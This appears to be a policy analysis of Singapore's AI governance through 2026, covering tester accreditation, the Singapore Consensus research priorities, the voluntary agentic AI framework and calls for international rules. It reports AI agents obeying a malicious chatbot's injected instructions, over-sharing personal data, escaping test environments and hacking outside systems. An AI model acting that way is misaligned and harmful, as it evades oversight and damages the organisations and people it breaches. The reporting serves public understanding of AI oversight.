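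On 18 May 2026, Teo announced a programme to accredit testing firms, saying that deployers "naturally ask the question: who can I trust as a tester?" AI Verify Foundation checks a firm's technical competence against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing applications built on language models. It also checks the firm's finances, track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) names six interested firms, at least five of which had been testers in the pilot. The Foundation has since announced the first accredited firms.

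This delivers part of what the government had promised since 2021, but accreditation applies to the tester, not the product. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cautions that a test covers only an agreed set of risks at one moment and that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe. A later update to the model could make the result obsolete. Testers are also commercial firms that seek customers among the companies whose products they judge. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and regulators deal with it partly through compulsory standards and penalties, which this programme lacks.

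Teo has set a higher goal than accreditation. In February 2026 she compared AI with a couch that IKEA has tested with perhaps 25,000 jumps so that parents do not need to test it themselves. She said it was unreasonable to expect users to impose safety conditions themselves, and that policymakers must decide where requirements should be mandatory. The couch buyer in her example also knows that the product passed its test, whereas someone using an application from the sandbox may not know that it was tested at all.

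### The Singapore Consensus

Better testing depends on research that no country is likely to finish alone. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss what that research should be. In her opening speech, Teo thanked the eight experts who had planned the meeting (*Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, 2025). They included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who work in North America, and Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin, of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

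*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of the meeting, divides the field into assessment, development and control. For an AI agent that can issue refunds, assessment researchers would measure how often a customer can trick it into paying out. Development researchers would look for ways to build an agent that resists such tricks, and control researchers would try to detect and stop a run of false refunds.

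The organisers started from existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and revised the text over several rounds of comments to find points of broad agreement. A text written this way tends to leave out what researchers dispute most, and agreeing on what to study does not commit anyone to fund the research or delay a product.

Teo said in her ATxSummit speech that the Consensus would form the basis of a ministers' roundtable that afternoon and shape their thinking on policy. IMDA's *Asia Tech x Singapore 2025 Recap* (2025) records the presentation to ministers but no resulting decision.

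Researchers met again in May 2026 to update the priorities. Teo had predicted in February that systems of several interacting agents would feature prominently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), posted in August, lists contributors from the EU's AI Office, India's IT ministry, Shanghai AI Lab, and the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. Teo told the May meeting that some of the projects had received offers of funding, but she did not say from whom or how much.

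### Why a small state wants a say

Singapore makes neither the leading models nor the most advanced chips, but it has long experience of organising countries in a similar position. In 1992 it founded the Forum of Small States at the United Nations. The forum now has 108 members, and Singapore later added a digital pillar to it for sharing experience. In 2024 Singapore produced an AI Playbook for Small States with Rwanda. Teo (2025), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI*, presented the playbook as one of several ways to cooperate before countries are ready for common standards.

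In February 2026, Teo gave her fullest explanation of why small states should care. Singapore does not own Boeing or Airbus, she said, but it cannot run a busy airport without concerning itself with how manufacturers build aircraft, engineers repair them and controllers manage air traffic. The comparison explains well why a country that imports AI needs its own expertise in safety, but not how it can get suppliers to meet its demands. Aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft and work with binding international standards, whereas Singapore has given itself no comparable power over AI models.

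Teo argues that small states should act together, preferably through the UN. Teo (2026), in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office*, said that AI governance was becoming fragmented and that the UN had the legitimacy to help different approaches work together. She asked for standard evaluation methods, and for help so that countries without large research communities can understand the technical evidence. In May she warned about dependence on a few companies and countries, whose systems others "cannot fully inspect".

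Her proposals in Geneva in July were less definite. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Teo called for a community of "AI gardeners" who would help each country's AI industry grow safely (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue for AI Governance*, 2026). The next day she joined a panel on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency set up and of which she is a founding member. There she made a more practical request, for guidance to countries on whom to buy from, what to buy and on what terms (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Response at the AI for Good Global Summit*, 2026). Such guidance could matter a good deal, because a small state negotiating alone has little power to make a large supplier share its test results.

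### Between Washington and Beijing

Cooperation with both the United States and China has become harder as each builds its own groupings. On 12 December 2025, a senior official from Teo's ministry attended the first summit of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology and economic security. MDDI (2025) listed Singapore as a signatory of the coalition's non-binding declaration. When the MP Louis Chua asked about Singapore's contributions and performance targets, MDDI (2026) mentioned possible cooperation in advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure but gave no targets.

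China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and invited Singapore to take part, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). MDDI (2026) told Parliament on 9 September 2026 that Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its other engagements with China. The ministry discouraged one-to-one comparisons between the initiatives, noting that Singapore has a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China.

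Singapore had therefore signed the American declaration and not yet answered the Chinese invitation. This is weak evidence that it has taken a side, since signing a non-binding text is a smaller step than joining an organisation. Teo has said that Singapore aims to remain a "trusted node". Teo (2026) explained in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI* that countries with advanced technology must be confident that Singapore will not abuse it if Singaporean companies are to keep their access. She said Singapore earns this trust by acting consistently in its own interests. The policy leaves Singapore free to work with both powers, but it also gives the government a reason to be careful about offending either.

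### How much influence Singapore has had

IMDA said in its 2025 recap that Singapore "has been influencing global norms for AI". Some of this is easy to confirm. Singapore chairs the AI governance working group of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and led work on the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the group later expanded to cover generative AI. The guide is probably the clearest example of Singapore's approach being written into a shared document, although, like Singapore's own framework, it is voluntary.

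Singapore may soon have a more technical example. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard that Singapore has proposed for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. The proposal builds on AI Verify and the Starter Kit. If other countries adopt the standard, companies unfamiliar with AI Verify could be using methods that IMDA helped to develop.

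Use of Singapore's governance tools abroad is harder to establish. Foreign companies took part in the pilot, which shows interest in testing but not that their governments changed any rules. The NIST mapping shows that two frameworks overlap, but NIST did not have to change its own framework to produce it. The most widely used export Teo mentioned in 2025 was SEA-LION, which is a language model for Southeast Asia with more than 200,000 downloads, not a governance tool. She has also said that the 12 questions from the 2023 conference informed the UN's advisory body on AI, but not what that body would have written without them.

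Singapore's turn as ASEAN chair in 2027 offers a better test. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the government plans to strengthen the region's ability to govern and test AI through international standards and common testing tools for agents. ASEAN was already working on safety benchmarks that reflect regional concerns. Teo wants to start with harmful AI-generated images and cyberattacks, because her fellow ministers already face complaints about such images and she fears they would lose interest in more theoretical risks. Singapore's proposals would still depend on the other ten members adopting them, and in September 2026 ASEAN had no common position on either Pax Silica or China's new organisation.

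## The 2026 speech and after: AI agents and the pressure for binding rules

Teo (2026) devoted most of *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026* to getting more companies to use AI. Speaking on 20 May, she promised help for 10,000 small and medium-sized businesses and described the new National AI Missions, which aim to transform connectivity, advanced manufacturing, healthcare and finance, sectors that make up over 40% of Singapore's GDP. At Changi Airport, for example, a new terminal will add capacity for about 50 million passengers a year, and Teo hoped AI could help move baggage and schedule landings.

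She said the missions had two "critical enablers". One was partnership with companies, and the other was governance, "because what we use in Singapore must be worthy of trust". She admitted that governance approaches were "far from settled" while the stakes were rising, and that internationally recognised rules would "take time to form". In the meantime, Singapore would tell companies what it expected, watch how this worked and adjust. She did not mention new legislation.

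Teo (2026) had explained the thinking three months earlier in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, a speech about AI agents. She wanted a shift from "reactive regulation" to "proactive preparation", in which the government would try out agents itself, give companies guidance, and build up testing, standards and a pool of independent testers. The contrast is a little unfair, because regulation can also be proactive. Regulators approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers, and Teo cited aviation in the same speech as an example of how the public comes to trust a system.

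### What the agent framework asks of companies

Her main example of governance in May was the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, voluntary guidance for companies that use AI agents. The government launched it at Davos in January 2026. According to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026), the government chose a global forum partly to make foreign suppliers aware of the guidance they should follow when serving clients in Singapore. IMDA published an updated version on the day of the summit speech, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

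An agent uses a language model to plan a task, then carries it out with tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent's "action-space" as what its tools and permissions allow it to do, and its autonomy as how far it chooses the steps itself. A coding agent that can read files but not change them has a small action-space, even if it decides for itself which files to read. An agent that browses the web, writes code and releases it without approval has a large action-space and a lot of autonomy.

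The first of the framework's four parts covers limits on what an agent can do. A company should decide whether a task suits an agent, then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. IMDA prefers limits built into the system to written instructions. If an agent must not delete customer records, the company should block its access to the delete function, because a model can fail to follow an instruction or an attacker can bypass it. Each agent should also have its own verifiable identity, linked to someone responsible for it. Users should generally not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

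The part on human accountability makes the company that deploys an agent responsible for its actions. The company should divide duties among managers, developers, security staff and users, and set its suppliers' obligations by contract. A person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. IMDA recognises that reviewers tire of approval requests and start to trust a system that has usually been right. It therefore suggests tracking how often they reject an action and how long they take, since someone who approves every request within two seconds is probably not reading them.

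Technical controls include testing the agent's whole workflow as well as its final answer, to check that it calls the right tools in the right order and asks for approval when it should. The company should run each test several times, since an agent may act differently on the same input. It should then release the agent gradually, keep logs that nobody can delete, and be able to stop the agent when something goes wrong.

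Finally, companies should help users act responsibly. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and which human to contact. Employees who work with agents need training, which should also maintain their basic skills so that they can take over if the agent fails.

IMDA has some evidence that agents need this much supervision. In a trial with Google, Singapore's government tested agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. One helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need. In another test, a malicious chatbot told the agent to open arbitrary web addresses, and the agent sometimes did so.

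### How one company limited its agent

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an agent that handles every request from staff. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The scores determined how much the agent could do alone.

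| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

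Of 1,000 requests, the agent would settle 600 without an engineer, prepare 300 for an engineer's approval and leave 100 to people. A reviewer audits a sample of the tier 1 cases biweekly.

Dayos justifies the freedom in tier 1 by saying that every action there is reversible, but that is doubtful. An attacker who obtained a new password by posing as an employee could copy confidential files before anyone noticed. Dayos could reverse the password reset but not the leak, and the audit might come days later or miss the case. It is also unclear why access requests are in tier 1 and changes to permissions in tier 3, since giving someone access often means changing their permissions.

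The case study reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but not how often the agent made mistakes. A regulator would want to know the error rate before making such a scheme compulsory.

### When would guidance become law?

MPs began asking about binding rules for agents before the framework existed. In October 2025, Andre Low asked for a specific plan to regulate them, and MDDI (2025) answered that broad laws, such as the personal data law, already covered many AI risks. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would make content filters and watermarks compulsory for high-risk tools. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing".

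On 6 May, two weeks before the summit, Sylvia Lim asked more pointedly how the ministry would ensure "meaningful human accountability" for agents that deal with the public when no rule explicitly required companies to disclose them. She also asked what would trigger a move from a voluntary code to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors.

In its written answer, MDDI (2026) said that companies should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should identify the points where a person must approve them. It said companies should also tell users upfront that they are interacting with an agent, and explain its capabilities and access to data. On enforceable standards, the ministry said that uses of agents and the right safeguards were "still evolving". It would monitor how each sector used agents, consult, learn from practice abroad and adjust the framework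 as necessary, but it did not say what would prompt a move to binding rules. Its answer on disclosure was circular, because Lim had asked about the lack of a requirement and the ministry pointed to a recommendation.

In the updated National AI Strategy, the government promises to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". On 7 July, Alex Yeo picked up this phrase and asked which risk factors or thresholds would justify regulating a high-risk use. He also asked whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as decisions about employment.

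MDDI (2026) replied that the need for regulation depends on how a company or agency deploys AI, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. If they do not, and the government can design a suitable response, it will act in good time, as it did with election deepfakes. The ministry said existing laws addressed many AI risks. Employers using AI would have to comply with the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, and the police could use the Online Criminal Harms Act against AI-enabled scams. Guidelines for finance and healthcare "may not be for compliance at the outset", but would give regulators useful feedback for future policies. The government would continue to study the matter.

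These are factors to weigh, and Yeo had also asked about thresholds. The condition that someone can design a suitable response restates Teo's 2024 argument that nobody yet knew enough about preventing AI harms to write good rules. Under this test, a serious harm that no law covers might still go unregulated.

Yeo's example shows how much room the test leaves. Suppose software rejects a job applicant because it misread her CV, and no human looks at the decision. The workplace law is not yet in force, and it deals with discrimination, so a plain mistake probably falls outside it. EU data protection law offers one possible response, a right to human intervention in many automated decisions. The best argument against copying it is IMDA's warning about tired reviewers. A company could meet a legal requirement for human review by paying someone to click "approve" all day. The ministry did not say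 whether it would require oversight.

MDDI relied on the July answer again in the next two months. In August, Cai Yinzhou asked about mandatory requirements for "high-consequence deployments", and MDDI (2026) referred him to that answer. In September, Cassandra Lee asked about compulsory disclosures for sensitive uses of AI, such as those involving healthcare or children. MDDI (2026) described IMDA's transparency guidelines for chatbots as a voluntary baseline and repeated the factors from the July answer.

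The ministry's caution is easier to defend for safety testing than for customer protection. There is no settled way to test whether an agent is safe, and IMDA says there is no consensus even on what counts as an agent, so a compulsory test could easily be a bad one. But a company does not need better science to tell customers that they are dealing with an agent, or to give them a human contact.

### AI models break out of their tests

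In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google soon said their AI had hacked other organisations too. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a health system database in June.

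Singapore's agent framework addresses companies that deploy agents, but the Hugging Face attack began in a developer's own tests. A Singaporean hospital could follow every recommendation and still be hacked by an agent it had never used. A Singaporean AI law might not protect it either, because the leading developers are foreign and Singapore would have trouble policing their laboratories. The incidents are therefore a better argument for international rules and stronger cyberdefences than for a domestic AI act.

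The government took some time to adjust. On 5 August Lee Hui Ying asked what it was doing in light of the reports about OpenAI's models, and MDDI (2026) referred her to a reply from 5 May, before OpenAI's disclosure. Teo had been franker at an IBM event on 21 July. *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (Young, 2026) quotes her as saying that the risks of agents are "honestly not completely well understood". She also noted that existing risk frameworks largely assume that humans take part in decisions, according to Fintech News Singapore, and called for careful testing before companies deploy agents.

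On 17 September Teo compared AI with civil aviation in a LinkedIn post. According to Lee, she argued that thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe, and that without such assurances nobody would board and the industry would never have grown. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI", she wrote.

Airlines cannot opt out of safety rules, so the comparison implies that some AI rules will be compulsory. It goes further than her 2024 comparison with road safety, which she used to explain why Singapore was waiting. But she gave no date, and for now she pointed to AI Verify and the model frameworks, which are voluntary, and to the work of the AI Safety Institute. She had been using aviation as an example since February, so the comparison alone is not evidence that the incidents changed her mind.

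Teo wrote on 2 October that the safeguards of companies developing the most advanced AI were important but insufficient. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026) lists content filters, user verification and testing before release. Criminals can avoid all of these, she argued, by downloading an openly available model and running it themselves. She was criticising the safeguards' limits against deliberate misuse, and did not accuse the developers of carelessness. Stricter duties on a company like OpenAI would not stop someone from using another developer's open model, and Teo concluded that Singapore had "no better alternative" than to strengthen its cyberdefences.

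In the same posts, she discussed agents that make mistakes or are tricked. For instance, a malicious website might mislead a shopping agent into buying things its user doesn't want. She said safeguards and human oversight should be stronger for actions that could have a bigger impact, and recommended IMDA's framework.

Four days later, CNA reported that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, and that nobody had reported a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent on its government agencies. The lack of reports is limited comfort, since Australia's breach became public three months after it happened. On 7 October Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, said the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents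 responsibly* (2026). Stronger safeguards could be legal duties or firmer guidance. Tan's remark fits firmer guidance at least as well, because the existing frameworks are voluntary.

### Calls for international rules

Singapore was bolder abroad than at home. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause, but that institutions to set safeguards and standards would help (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). His proposal covers common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international body (CNA, 2026, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*).

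Balakrishnan called loss of control over AI agents "a very real risk" in remarks quoted in IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). He did not want to halt development, and compared safeguards to a car's brakes and seat belts, as Teo had. He cited the UN agreements on climate change and the law of the sea as precedents for a convention on AI. The climate convention set general aims and left most detailed commitments to later agreements, so a similar treaty on AI might impose few obligations for years. His request is still far more ambitious than the community of "AI gardeners" that Teo proposed in July.

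In late September Singapore also joined the EU and about 20 other countries in a declaration calling for stronger safeguards on the most advanced models. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a more practical proposal when leaders met online on 28 October. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, as the aviation industry does. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and what to report, exchange the information securely, and see what worked before considering a wider scheme.

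Wong observed that what is now known about the safety of these models comes from their developers, and that users also encounter failures that existing reporting rules may not cover. The pilot's value would depend on whether companies had to take part, which Wong left open. A company has little reason to report an embarrassing failure voluntarily, and aviation relies partly on compulsory reports.

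### Identifying an agent

Information about an incident is of limited use if nobody can tell whose agent caused it. On 4 November the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry where others could check an agent's identity and what its owner had authorised it to do. Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, supported the aim. In her view, AsiaOne reports, confidence depends on knowing an agent's identity, what it may do and who is accountable for it.

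If an agent asks a bank to transfer S$5,000 for a customer, the bank needs to know that the agent acts for her and that she has authorised a payment of that size. It also needs a record of the transaction in case she later disputes it. IMDA explains in the framework that ordinary login systems handle this poorly because their designers assumed one user per identity. But an agent may serve several people with different permissions, or create further agents to do part of the work.

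Several partial solutions are under way. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, is developing a system with banks and AI companies to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and to keep records for auditors. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system, which links web addresses to computers, could also identify agents. GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building an internal registry of public agencies' AI agents and the officers responsible for them.

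Lau said the government would build on emerging standards and assess whether a national registry "may eventually be needed". Waiting is reasonable, because an agent that works across borders needs an identity that foreign companies recognise, and a purely Singaporean registry could soon be obsolete. A registry would also do little about incidents like those of mid-2026, since an agent that has escaped its test environment is unlikely to identify itself through a registry. Lau told Parliament, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us". The general guidance on who is accountable for agents is still voluntary.

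### The same policy, or a new one?

There is a good case that Singapore was only applying its old policy. Since 2024 Teo had said that the government would use existing laws, fill particular gaps and wait for better evidence before going further. MDDI's answer to Yeo follows the same reasoning, and the ministry repeated it after the Hugging Face attack. The agent framework extends the voluntary guidance of 2019 to a new technology. The phrase "where necessary and effective" also describes what Singapore had already done about election deepfakes and data centres.

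The argument that the government's position changed rests on ministers' statements from September onwards. Teo now expected AI to need something like aviation's safety system. The government was studying safeguards for high-risk uses in general, whereas its earlier laws had each dealt with a single harm. The foreign minister wanted a treaty. These statements are hard to reconcile with a belief that voluntary guidance will be enough in the long run.

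Up to early November, the change was mostly in Singapore's foreign policy and in where Teo expected regulation to end up. None of the autumn statements created a legal duty for companies using AI agents in Singapore. A compulsory rule on human approval or incident reporting, even in a single sector, would be much stronger evidence of a new policy than another edition of the framework.
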